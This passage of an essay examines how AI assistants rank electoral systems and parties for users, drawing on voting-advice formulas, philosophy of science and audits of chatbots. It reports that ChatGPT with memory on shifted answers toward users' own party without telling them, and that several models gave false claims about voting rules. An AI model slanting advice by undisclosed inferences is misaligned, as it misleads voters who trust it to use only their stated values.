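Ranking proposals only by the user's stated values addresses the main complaint against each of the other positions, because it uses the user's own weights and still gives a busy voter an answer. The difficulties lie in getting from the user's aims to a ranking, which requires someone to choose criteria, score the systems and combine the scores. It is also unclear how many users can say what they want.

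### The honest broker

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, describes a human version of this role in *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book about scientists who advise governments. He distinguishes four roles and illustrates them with a visitor who asks where to eat in an unfamiliar town. A pure scientist only explains nutrition. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as which restaurants serve fish. An issue advocate recommends one restaurant. An honest broker of policy alternatives lists the restaurants with their food, prices and locations, and the visitor chooses.

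The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* quotes Pielke's definition of an honest broker as someone who expands or clarifies the options so that the decision-maker can "reduce choice based on his or her own preferences and values". A conditional ranking goes further, because the assistant reduces the choice for the user. It stays close to Pielke's idea only if the values are the user's own and the user can see how different values would change the result. An assistant that says only "Mixed-member proportional suits you best" doesn't meet that condition.

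In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke writes that any individual will struggle to be an honest broker, because everyone has biases that make it hard to see an issue from several perspectives. He also warns that experts who don't think about which role they are playing tend to slip into "stealth issue advocacy". A single model that advises millions of people has the same problem as a single expert.

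Some critics doubt that anyone can be an honest broker. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who accepts that all analysis serves some interests and not others, and tries to help people solve problems together. The essay notes that Pielke compares brokering to an online travel portal. But a portal that sorts flights by price and duration, and not by emissions, influences the choice before the traveller enters any preferences.

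### Voting advice applications

Voters already use tools that rank parties this way. A voting advice application asks people about policies, compares their answers with the positions of parties or candidates, and ranks the matches by a published formula. According to Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, these tools exist in as many as 30 countries, where 10 to 50 percent of voters often consult them.

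Germany's Wahl-O-Mat has one of the simplest formulas, which its operator, the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), sets out in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022). The user agrees with each statement, disagrees, stays neutral or skips it. A party gets 2 points for taking the same position as the user, 1 point if exactly one of them is neutral, and none if they take opposite sides. The user can mark statements as especially important, which doubles their points. The match with party $j$ is

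$$\text{match}_j = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_i 2 w_i}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the party's points on statement $i$, and $w_i$ is 2 for a marked statement, 1 for any other answered statement and 0 for a skipped one. In bpb's example, the user answers 36 of 38 statements and marks 7 of them, so the most a party could score is 29 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 86. A party with 54 points matches the user at 62.8 percent, and a party with 29 points at 33.7 percent. Anyone can check the result with a pencil.

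Other formulas are just as easy to publish but give different advice. According to Smartvote's *Voting recommendation*, the Swiss application used straight-line distance until 2025. This measure squares the differences between a voter's answers and a candidate's, adds the squares and takes the square root of the total. Smartvote now uses "city-block" distance, which adds the differences without squaring them.

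Suppose "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, and a voter says "yes" to four questions. One candidate says "yes" to three of them and "rather no" to the fourth. Another says "rather yes" to all four. The first candidate is closer by city-block distance (75 against 100), but the second is closer by straight-line distance (50 against 75). Straight-line distance squares each difference, which makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. A voter might reasonably prefer either measure.

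These choices affect many people's results. Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, recalculated the advice given to users of the Dutch StemWijzer and found that most would have received different advice under another distance measure. Using Smartvote data from the 2019 and 2023 Swiss elections, Berdoz and colleagues estimated that someone manipulating the tool could get a party recommended up to 105 percent more often by changing the matching method, and up to 261 percent more often by selecting favourable questions. Under the straight-line formula, some parties could have quadrupled their recommendations by softening every answer from "yes" to "rather yes".

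So a published formula isn't necessarily neutral. But because Smartvote publishes its method, outsiders could work out whom it helps and by how much.

### A ranking of three electoral systems

An assistant could rank electoral systems in much the same way, using aims instead of policy statements. Suppose a user asks how to elect a national parliament and names three aims. They want seats to match votes, they want to know who is responsible for the government and be able to remove them, and they want someone in parliament who represents their area. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are invented.

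| System | Proportionality | Clear accountability | Local representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Mixed-member proportional | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| List proportional | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The user divides a total weight of 1 among the aims. The assistant multiplies each system's score on an aim by the weight of that aim, then adds up the results. For someone who gives proportionality 0.6 and the other aims 0.2 each, plurality gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.8, mixed-member gets 7.8 and list proportional gets 7.0. For someone who gives accountability 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, plurality gets 7.6, mixed-member gets 6.2 and list proportional gets 4.2. Changing only the weights moves plurality from last to first.

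The assistant can also report where the order changes. If the weight on local representation stays at 0.2 and the weight on proportionality is $p$, accountability gets $0.8 - p$. Plurality then scores $9 - 7p$ and mixed-member scores $5.4 + 4p$, so plurality is ahead when $11p < 3.6$, or $p$ is below about 0.33. List proportional scores $2.8 + 7p$ and never comes first here, because it would need $p$ to be above 0.87 and $p$ cannot exceed 0.8. It can win with other weights, but only if the weight on local representation is below about 0.17.

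A user learns more from a threshold than from a single ranking. Someone who gives proportionality a weight of 0.6 learns that they could lower that weight a good deal and still prefer the mixed-member system. Someone who gives it 0.35 gets the same winner but is close to the threshold. Few people know their own priorities to the nearest 0.05, so for that person the two systems are practically tied. Once the weight on local representation is fixed, the user only has to decide whether proportionality deserves more or less than about a third of the total.

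Thresholds also help when two members of a reform committee accept the scores but want different systems. The members can see that their dispute is about how much proportionality matters, and stop arguing about how the systems work.

### Two assemblies that chose different systems

Two Canadian provinces have asked ordinary citizens to do this kind of weighing. British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly of 2004 had 160 members, chosen mostly by lot, and a chair. The members spent most of a year learning about electoral systems, holding public hearings and deliberating. Ontario's assembly of 2006–07, with 103 members and a chair, followed a similar programme and studied much the same evidence.

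Both assemblies rejected plurality, but they chose different replacements. British Columbia's members preferred the single transferable vote to a mixed-member system by 123 to 31. Ontario's members preferred a mixed-member system to the single transferable vote by about three to one.

We would expect this if the choice depends on values as well as facts. British Columbia's members wanted voters to be able to choose between candidates of the same party, which the single transferable vote allows and closed party lists don't. Ontario's members wanted to keep one local representative for each district, which a mixed-member system does.

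However, both assemblies gave nearly the same three aims for their recommendations: fair results, local representation and more choice for voters. They differed over what these words meant. In British Columbia, "choice" meant ranking individual candidates, while in Ontario it meant having one vote for a local candidate and another for a party. An assistant that gave "local representation" a weight of 0.2 and calculated a ranking would have missed such differences. It would first have to ask whether the user wants a single local member or would accept several from a larger area.

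Two cases can't show that values made the difference. The assemblies had different teachers and chairs, and British Columbia's members had recently seen one party win 77 of 79 seats with 58 percent of the vote. The wider public, which hadn't spent months on the question, was also less enthusiastic than the assemblies. In 2005 the British Columbia proposal won 57.7 percent in a referendum that required 60, and in 2007 Ontario's voters rejected their assembly's proposal by 63 percent to 37.

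### Values in the scores

In the worked example, the user controls the weights but the assistant supplies the scores. If the scores also depend on values, the assistant's own judgment still affects the ranking.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

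Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to decisions that come before the conclusion, such as how to classify the data. One of her examples is a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. A scientist who counts the borderline slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who doesn't. Either classification could be wrong, and the two mistakes harm different people.

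The accountability score for the mixed-member system is a borderline case of this kind, because it depends on how the assistant measures accountability. An assistant that follows Carey and Hix in counting the parties in government might lower the score from 5 to 3, because these systems usually produce coalitions. One that looks at whether voters do remove governments might point to New Zealand and raise it to 7. Plurality leads until the weight on proportionality reaches 0.40 if the score is 3, but only until 0.22 if it is 7. A user who gives proportionality a weight of 0.3 would get plurality from the first assistant and the mixed-member system from the second, although both used only the values the user stated.

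Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists needn't accept hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. An assistant could similarly tell the user that the threshold is between 0.22 and 0.40, depending on how one measures accountability. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability itself means accepting a hypothesis. He has a point, since someone also has to decide that 3 and 7 are the reasonable limits. But showing the user the range and the reason for it lets them object, which they couldn't do if they saw only a 5.

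The choice of criteria is harder to fix. The example leaves out the cost of running elections, how easily voters understand the ballot, and how many women or members of minorities win seats. A user who names three aims may not have thought of a fourth, and an assistant that suggests more aims will influence the result by which ones it suggests.

### When an assistant knows only the order

Weighted scores also require the assistant to know how much better one system is than another on each aim, and often it knows only which is better. The philosopher Samir Okasha examined this problem for scientists choosing between theories in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011). Thomas Kuhn had named five criteria for a good theory, including accuracy, simplicity and scope, and had argued that there are many reasonable ways to weigh them. Okasha applied Arrow's theorem by treating the criteria as voters.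 If each criterion only ranks the theories, and there are at least three theories, no method of combining the rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions, one of which is now that no single criterion may always prevail. This suggested that there might be no acceptable method, although Kuhn had thought there were many.

If an assistant ignores the sizes of the scores and ranks the three electoral systems only by their places on each aim, adding more systems can reverse the order of two of them. Suppose it gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Plurality is first on two aims and last on the other, so it gets 7 points. Mixed-member is second on all three and gets 6. The user then asks about two more systems, and both rank between mixed-member and the last-placed system on every aim. First place is now worth 5 points and last place 1. Mixed-member is still second on every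 aim and gets 12, while plurality gets 11. Mixed-member now leads, although nobody has learned anything new about either system.

To avoid Arrow's result, Okasha follows the economist Amartya Sen in using more information than rankings contain. The result no longer applies if the scores measure how much better one option is than another and those differences can be compared across criteria. With equal weights, the scores in the table put mixed-member ahead of plurality by 7.0 to 6.7, and adding other systems can't change that.

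Some aims are easier to measure than others. Political scientists can measure proportionality with Gallagher's index, but they have no agreed unit for local representation, so a score of 7 rather than 6 is close to a guess. Comparing the aims is harder still, because giving local representation a weight of 0.2 means little until the user knows what scores of 0 and 10 stand for. An assistant would do better to ask about a concrete exchange, such as whether the user would accept a much larger district with five members if this made the parliament nearly proportional. Where the scores are too rough for that, it should report only the comparisons that hold under any reasonable scoring.

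### Aims that users haven't worked out

In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Andrew Hall argues that an assistant should correct users on factual questions, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves, but take their values "as declared, not inferred". His views on false balance also support the case for some verdicts.

One of Hall's readers replied that this would be no use to 95 percent of voters, who haven't thought through the issues clearly. The figure is a guess, but the problem is real and probably worse for electoral systems than for parties. Many people know what they think about taxes or immigration, but far fewer have asked themselves how much one-party government is worth to them. The reader suggested that the assistant start with any preference the user can state, then ask about others on which the options differ. This seems right, although the user can also infer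 from each question what the assistant considers important.

An assistant that doesn't ask about a user's values may guess them from what it remembers about the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project tested how memory affects answers in an audit of ChatGPT, which covered 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each question went through the user's own account twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off, which let the researchers allow for ordinary variation between answers to the same question. Two models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no indication of whether it had used memory.

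With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The shift is small, and the researchers describe the analysis as preliminary. Individual answers sometimes changed much more. When a Democrat in Michigan said that protecting democracy mattered most and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer with memory off but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. Some of that difference may be chance, since ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary.

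The questions about voting advice were requests for a conditional ranking, since they named a priority, such as "I care most about my cost of living", and then asked whom to vote for. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on. According to the project, most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT's behaviour was nearly the opposite of the middle position, because the values users stated hardly ever led to an open recommendation, while information they hadn't mentioned influenced the answers without their being told.

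A user can also state an aim that others would find objectionable. A party official might ask which electoral system would best keep the party in power. The assistant can answer this factual question truthfully, and a historian or an opponent might want the same answer. But ranking systems by how well they serve an aim gives no reason to think the aim is good, and an assistant would obscure this if it called the top system "best" without restating the aim.

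### How well assistants match people to parties

Even when a user states clear values, the assistant has to apply them correctly. Researchers have tested this mainly by having assistants recommend political parties, because they can compare those recommendations with the result of a formula.

The most detailed test is by Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*. They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. The respondents had given their positions on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change on a scale from 1 to 11, and had rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave only these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and asked it which party each person should vote for. For comparison, they calculated each person's agreement with each party as

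$$\text{agreement}_j = -\sum_i w_i\,\lvert x_i - z_{ij}\rvert$$

where $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$, $w_i$ is its importance to them, and $z_{ij}$ is party $j$'s position according to a survey of experts. Perfect agreement gives 0, and every disagreement makes the figure more negative.

Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70 percent of voters. If people had followed its advice instead of voting as they did, just over half would have voted for a party closer to their views on the three issues, and about 12 percent for one further away. People with the least interest in politics stood to gain 43 percent more than those with the most. This matters because the typical users of voting advice applications are young, well educated and already interested in politics, while assistants reach many of the people these applications miss.

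Gemini's mistakes followed a pattern. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the voters, compared with about 20 percent under the formula, and the far-left Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent. Most errors stayed on the correct side of the left-right divide. The additional AfD voters were mostly people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini may have placed the parties differently from the experts, or brought in considerations that nobody asked for. Atkinson and Saproza couldn't tell which, and neither could a voter who received the advice. The formula covers only three issues, so it can't settle whom anyone should vote for, but a voter can at least see how it reached its answer.

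The Japanese results are more lopsided. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, sent five models 36,300 queries from invented voters during the campaign for the February 2026 general election. Each query gave the voter's gender and area and, in most cases, one opinion on the policy that mattered most to them. The models had to choose one of eleven parties. Left-leaning opinions made all five models more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. When the voter opposed changing the constitution, the chance of a Communist recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

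Matching on policy can't explain this, because on every issue where the Communists held the left-leaning position, at least one other party held it too. Miyazaki and Hall point to the Communists' open website and party newspaper, which models often cited, while major newspapers block AI companies' software from reading their sites. But when the researchers turned web search off, the pattern persisted, though it was much weaker in two of the models, so live searches can't be the whole explanation. The same material could still have reached the models through their training data.

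The prompt also contributed to the result, because it required the models to name a single party. One opinion isn't enough to choose between eleven parties, and a careful adviser would have said that several fit and asked about a second issue. When the voter gave no opinion, GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party in 55 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 66 percent. Both refused far less often when the voter gave one opinion. A single stated value seems to have been enough for them to recommend a party, whether or not it was enough to decide between the parties.

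Three smaller tests also found poor matching. Researchers in Denmark built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's questionnaire. In *Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, the University of Copenhagen reports that the models recommended three parties disproportionately often, while some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first. A model that never picks Venstre, a major party, would presumably fail to match even Venstre's own candidates, though uneven results alone wouldn't show an error, because some parties' positions may fit more people. The Dutch data protection authority found that chatbots chose one of the same two parties in 56 percent of cases, whatever the user had told them, according to Euronews (2025). Liberties, a European civil rights group, tested ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's 2026 campaign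 and concluded that neither reliably matched voters with parties.

The errors don't follow a simple rule that a developer could correct for. The Dutch chatbots favoured the two parties that forecasters expected to win the most seats, but the party favoured in Japan, the Communists, is small, and some of the Danish models overlooked a large party. In several countries, assistants found roughly the right part of the political spectrum but kept choosing the same party within it. If they did the same with electoral systems, someone who asked for proportionality might always hear about the mixed-member system and never about the single transferable vote.

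One remedy is to calculate the ranking outside the model. The assistant would talk with the user until their aims were clear, and a published formula and table of scores would then produce the ranking and its thresholds. Anyone could check the arithmetic, and two users with the same aims would get the same result. Whoever wrote the table would still have power over the ranking, much as the people who choose Smartvote's questions can affect which parties it recommends.

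## What models say when asked to rank electoral systems

Researchers can compare an assistant's recommendation of a political party with the result of a formula. There is no agreed formula for ranking electoral systems, but anyone can check an assistant's reasons against the theorems and the election record, and can repeat the question to see whether the recommendation stays the same.

### A vote among 20 models

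Opper, a company that sells access to AI models from many developers, runs a public website called the AI Roundtable. A visitor writes a question, usually lists the permitted answers, and picks the models. Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable* describes two formats. In a poll, each model answers once, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer normally adds) and no indication that other models are answering too. A debate starts the same way, but if the models disagree, each one receives the others' votes and reasons and votes again.

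In Opper's 2026 poll, *USA election system should be replaced with*, 20 models chose from four options. Nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, picked STAR voting. Eight, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, picked ranked-choice voting, and three picked approval voting. None picked score voting, in which the highest total score wins without a runoff.

The poll's wording presupposes that the United States should replace its plurality system, and models had no option to keep it. The options also left out proportional representation, the two-round runoff and every Condorcet rule. The poll is therefore evidence of how models rank four reforms when they have to, but not of whether they prefer any of them to plurality.

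The models also had no option to decline. Another session, Opper's *If you could vote for the next us president*, offered Gavin Newsom, JD Vance and "abstain", and all four models abstained. Models may rank voting rules more readily than politicians, but a forced choice doesn't show that they would volunteer one.

Each model voted only once, and if one had switched from STAR to ranked-choice voting, ranked-choice voting would have won 9 to 8. The host also has a commercial interest. Opper is developing a product in which several models settle a difficult task together, and Wunderlich writes that agreement among five leading models is "a stronger signal than any single answer". The company benefits if panels of models seem reliable, though it has no obvious reason to favor a particular voting rule.

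### Checking the reasons

Five of the eight models that chose ranked-choice voting wrote that it "eliminates" the spoiler effect. The 100-voter election disproves this, because R wins when L is on the ballot and C wins when L is not. The system does protect against minor candidates and clones, so telling the Irvine resident that "it greatly reduces the spoiler problem" would be much easier to defend.

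All three models that chose approval voting made the same claim about it. The claim holds only if voters don't change their other marks when a candidate withdraws. Suppose everyone in the 100-voter election marks only their favourite, and L wins with 40. If R withdraws and R's 35 supporters mark C instead, C wins with 60, which makes R a spoiler.

Kimi K2.6 incorrectly wrote that STAR voting eliminates spoilers. A losing candidate can change who wins even if voters' scores for the other candidates stay the same. Suppose three voters give Z 5 points, X 4 and Y 3, while two voters give X 5, Y 4 and Z 0. X has 22 points, Y has 17 and Z has 15, so X and Y meet in the runoff and X wins. Without Y, Z would reach the runoff and beat X by three votes to two.

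Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most technical answer, and much of it was right. It noted that ranked-choice voting fails monotonicity and can eliminate a Condorcet winner, as it did in Alaska in 2022. It also claimed that STAR "satisfies more desirable voting criteria", but that depends on which criteria are counted. STAR and ranked-choice voting each satisfy exactly one of monotonicity, participation, independence of clones and electing Condorcet winners, and adding later-no-harm puts ranked-choice voting ahead. Claude also cited simulations in which STAR has lower "Bayesian regret", a measure of how far voters' average satisfaction falls short of the best possible. That measure counts the strength of people's preferences, which not everyone thinks should matter.

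Seven of the eight models that chose ranked-choice voting recommended it as the practical or feasible reform, and Mistral Large 3 credited it with "broad political acceptability". None of the eight mentioned the state bans. Four cited Alaska as a success without mentioning that the system eliminated a Condorcet winner there or that voters nearly repealed it in 2024. An Irvine resident who read only these answers would have a poor idea of how contested the system is.

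Some of the mistakes were more basic. Mistral wrote that STAR voting requires voters to both score and rank the candidates, when they only score them. Llama 4 Scout credited STAR with reducing voter suppression, which has nothing to do with how officials count ballots. GLM 5.1 wrote that STAR had no real-world use, which contradicts Kimi's claim that a pilot in Oregon proved it viable.

Chatbots often make factual errors when answering questions about elections more generally. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. Those questions were about news rather than voting theory, so the rate doesn't apply to the Opper polls.

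### Asking again

Opper's site also has a debate with the same question and the same four options, held as a second session of *USA election system should be replaced with*. Six of the 20 models took part. A debate's first round works like a poll, so their first-round votes are a small test of whether the verdicts repeat.

| Model | Poll | Debate, first round | Debate, final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
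| GPT-5.5 | STAR | STAR | STAR |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | STAR | STAR | STAR |
| GLM 5.1 | Ranked-choice | STAR | STAR |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Ranked-choice | Approval | Approval |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ranked-choice | Ranked-choice | STAR |
| Grok 4.3 | Approval | Approval | STAR |

Two of the six models gave a different verdict in the debate's first round than in the poll, before any other model could have influenced them. In the poll, Gemini 3.5 Flash called ranked-choice voting the most "politically feasible" replacement and wrote that approval voting lacked public familiarity and legal precedents. In the debate, it called approval voting the most "pragmatic and viable" replacement. GLM 5.1 first recommended ranked-choice voting as proven, then called it inferior to STAR in the debate. If these two had voted in the poll as they did in the debate's first round, STAR would have won by 10 to 6,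 with 4 for approval.

Language models generate text partly at random, so some variation is normal. Asking six models twice is too small a sample to estimate how often verdicts change, but it shows that a user can't assume a verdict will repeat.

DeepSeek and Grok changed their votes after reading the other answers. DeepSeek cited Claude's points that ranked-choice voting isn't monotonic and that its ballots are harder to audit locally because polling places can't simply add up their own totals. Both points are true. But none of the final answers mentioned later-no-harm or independence of clones, which ranked-choice voting satisfies and STAR doesn't, so the models that switched had read only part of the comparison.

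### Changing the menu

Models give different answers again when they have no list to choose from. In Opper's *USA election should be reformed*, 14 models responded in their own words. All of them favoured reform, and most concentrated on gerrymandering, campaign money and the Electoral College. Six recommended ranked-choice voting, and none mentioned STAR or approval voting.

Three of those six, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, had chosen another system in the 20-model poll. The two answers can be consistent, since someone can think STAR is the best rule and ranked-choice voting the most likely improvement. But Claude also described the facts differently. In the poll it used Alaska as an example of ranked-choice voting failing, while in the open session it wrote that Alaska had used the system "successfully" and that ranked-choice voting let people vote without fear of spoilers.

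A yes/no version of Opper's *USA election should be reformed* also produced 14 votes for reform and none against. We can learn little from this result because "reform" covers anything from paper audits to abolishing the Electoral College. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude both cited the word's breadth as a reason for voting yes.

The open debate in Opper's *the best election system when electing government leaders* had four participants. According to the summary, which another model writes, all four rejected plurality, but they disagreed about what is best:

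- Claude Opus 4.7 wanted a two-round runoff for the executive and proportional representation, ideally mixed-member, for the legislature.
- GPT-5.4 wrote that no system is best everywhere, but preferred a parliamentary government with proportional representation as a general default.
- Grok 4.20 chose ranked-choice voting for electing a single leader.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the best system depends on what a country values, and suggested different systems for different priorities. This was close to a conditional ranking.

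Claude wrote that "it depends" is a weak answer to a design question, but its own answer contains a serious mistake. It rejected ranked-choice voting because that system can eliminate a broadly acceptable candidate who has few first choices ("center-squeeze"), and it claimed that a two-round runoff produces majority winners "without spoilers". In the 100-voter election, both systems eliminate C, and L is a spoiler under both. A top-two runoff in Alaska would also have eliminated Begich if people's first choices had stayed the same.

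The summary of this debate is misleading too. It described proportional parliamentary systems and two-round runoffs as "the premier choices", although Grok had recommended neither and Gemini had denied that any system was best everywhere. A visitor who read only the headline would wrongly conclude that the four answers agreed.

A Japanese session, Opper's *最良の選挙制度は?* ("What is the best electoral system?"), did include the country's existing system as an option. Japan uses a parallel system, in which some members win local seats and others come from party lists, but the list seats don't compensate parties for disproportionate local results. Five of six models chose the parallel system, and GPT-5.4 chose proportional representation. Mixed-member proportional wasn't an option. Kimi K2.5 supported its choice by wrongly citing Germany, which uses mixed-member proportional, as a success for the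 parallel system.

Models don't always back the existing system when it is an option, however. All six models in Opper's *Should the electoral college be abolished* voted to abolish it, mainly on the grounds that every vote should count equally. People disagree about that value, and although a calculation can check the models' supporting figures, it can't show that their verdict is correct. Kimi K2.5 wrote that a voter in Wyoming has about three times the influence of one in California, and Claude Opus 4 put the ratio at 3.6. Dividing each state's electors by its population in the 2020 census gives about 3.8. GLM 5.1, a later version of one of the six, wrote that the federal principle behind the Electoral College was worth preserving in some form when it could answer in its own words in the open session on reform.

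### What models know about voting theory

A model might give poor reasons because it doesn't know the theory, or because it knows the theory but doesn't apply it. In February 2026, the social choice researcher Dominik Peters tested whether models know the theory (*Social Choice Quiz Results*, Peters 2026). He gave each of ten models 25 multiple-choice questions in a single prompt, with web access off where possible. Most questions had more than one right answer, and a model scored a point only if it selected every right answer and no wrong one.

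Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20. Gemini 3 Flash, which took the quiz twice, scored 16 and 17. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each scored 12. Grok and OpenAI's o3 each scored 8, Mistral scored 6, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 5. Random guessing would score much lower, since a question with five boxes has 31 possible sets of ticks.

These totals are slightly too low for some models because the answer key has an error. One question asks which formulas never take a seat from a party because the chamber has grown. The key omits Balinski and Young's formula, and no attempt received credit for the question. With the key corrected, six of the 11 attempts would gain a point, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's, whose total would rise to 21.

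The models did best on the material closest to the Irvine resident's question, the properties of rules that elect one winner. On seven questions about these rules, 49 of 77 answers were completely right by Peters's answer key. The models got 13 of 33 completely right on three questions about electing committees from approval ballots, and 6 of 44 on four questions about dividing goods fairly.

Even so, some models got basic facts about ranked-choice voting wrong. In four of the 11 attempts, the model failed to tick it as independent of clones. GPT-5.1 and Mistral ticked it as satisfying the participation criterion, which it doesn't.

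Ten of the 11 attempts missed a harder question about the same system. It asks how many times, at most, someone has to ask a voter "Which of these candidates do you like best?" to find the ranked-choice winner, with $n$ voters and $m$ candidates. The obvious method asks everyone again after each elimination, which takes a number of questions proportional to $nm$, and that was the answer the models gave. But only the eliminated candidate's supporters need asking again. With $k$ candidates left, the last-placed has at most $n/k$ supporters, so the total is at most

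$$n + \frac{n}{m} + \frac{n}{m-1} + \dots + \frac{n}{3},$$

which grows in proportion to $n \log m$. For 1,000 voters and 10 candidates, this comes to about 2,400 questions instead of 9,000. The mistake wouldn't harm a voter, but it suggests that the models had described the usual count without looking for a shorter one.

These scores are from February 2026, so they are weak evidence about the best models now. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8 points more than the model it replaced, and newer models from several companies would very likely do better still. But lack of knowledge may not be the main problem. Claude Opus 4.7 could explain exactly how ranked-choice voting can eliminate a centrist, yet it recommended a runoff with the same defect.

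Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer to 22 of the 25 questions on both attempts. This is a result from only one model, but it fits the expectation that models repeat their answers more reliably on questions with a definite answer than on which electoral system is best.

### Whether models can vote strategically

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model can find a tactical vote, which is harder than stating that a rule is open to tactical voting. The model plays one of five voters choosing among three to five candidates. It receives its own preferences, everyone else's ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and it returns a ballot.

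The benchmark has 600 elections under five rules, including plurality, approval and ranked-choice voting. For each election, a program tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, to check whether a dishonest one would have helped. A tactical ballot can improve the result in 300 of the elections, and the rest test whether a model votes tactically when it has nothing to gain. Each election comes with four sets of instructions. One asks the model to vote honestly, one reminds it of the civic importance of honesty, one tells it to get the best result it can, and one tells it to act as an expert.

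Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report baselines for judging later results, but no model scores. A random ballot improves the outcome in 22 percent of the elections where improvement is possible, so a model that managed 25 percent would have shown almost no skill. The benchmark therefore doesn't yet show whether an assistant could give the Irvine resident sound tactical advice. Even a good score wouldn't fully show this, because real voters don't know how everyone else has voted.

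### How the instructions change the answer

In 2026, The Washington Post ran a broader test of whether assistants take sides on political questions. It put 30 questions to each of six models and classified every answer as giving left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* lists the Electoral College among the issues that such answers could frame for voters.

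Nearly all the one-sided answers leaned left. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Gab's Arya in 50 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent, and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7 percent and gave both sides in the other 93 percent.

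The Post told the models to use no more than 30 words and to write at a ninth-grade level. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on two models and removed these constraints in stages. The last stage also dropped "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and kept only those on which at least 30 percent of each party's supporters took that party's side.

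| Test | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Thirty words leave little room for a second side, so the effect of the limit isn't surprising. The instruction "Do not give the essay a title" also seemed to matter, though the difference was within the margin of error. The essay's author suspects that the word "essay" prompts models to argue for one side.

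However, an answer can give both sides and still reach a verdict. When two newer models rescored the final set of answers, they marked 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's and 29.5 percent of Claude's as showing at least some preference for the left-leaning side. If an answer set out the cases for and against the Electoral College and then recommended abolishing it, the Post's three categories would miss the recommendation.

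The models in the Opper polls were similarly constrained, since they had to name one option. An assistant that gives the Irvine resident a careful 500-word survey might give a verdict if the resident adds "in one sentence, please". To test how stable an assistant's verdict is, someone would have to ask many times, varying the order of the options, whether the present system is on the list, and the length of answer requested. Until someone does this, the resident has good reason to trust an assistant's account of how ranked-choice voting works more than its claim about which system is best, and to check even that account when it contains a word like "eliminates".

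## Whether models lean politically

A political lean is a systematic tendency to favour one side of political disputes. Random variation in an assistant's verdicts largely cancels out across many users, but a lean doesn't. An assistant might recommend ranked-choice voting in 70 of 100 conversations and plurality in 10, and no single user would notice anything odd. A lean could also affect an assistant that never gives a verdict, by influencing which arguments it puts first in a survey or what scores it supplies for a conditional ranking.

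### Four ways to measure a lean

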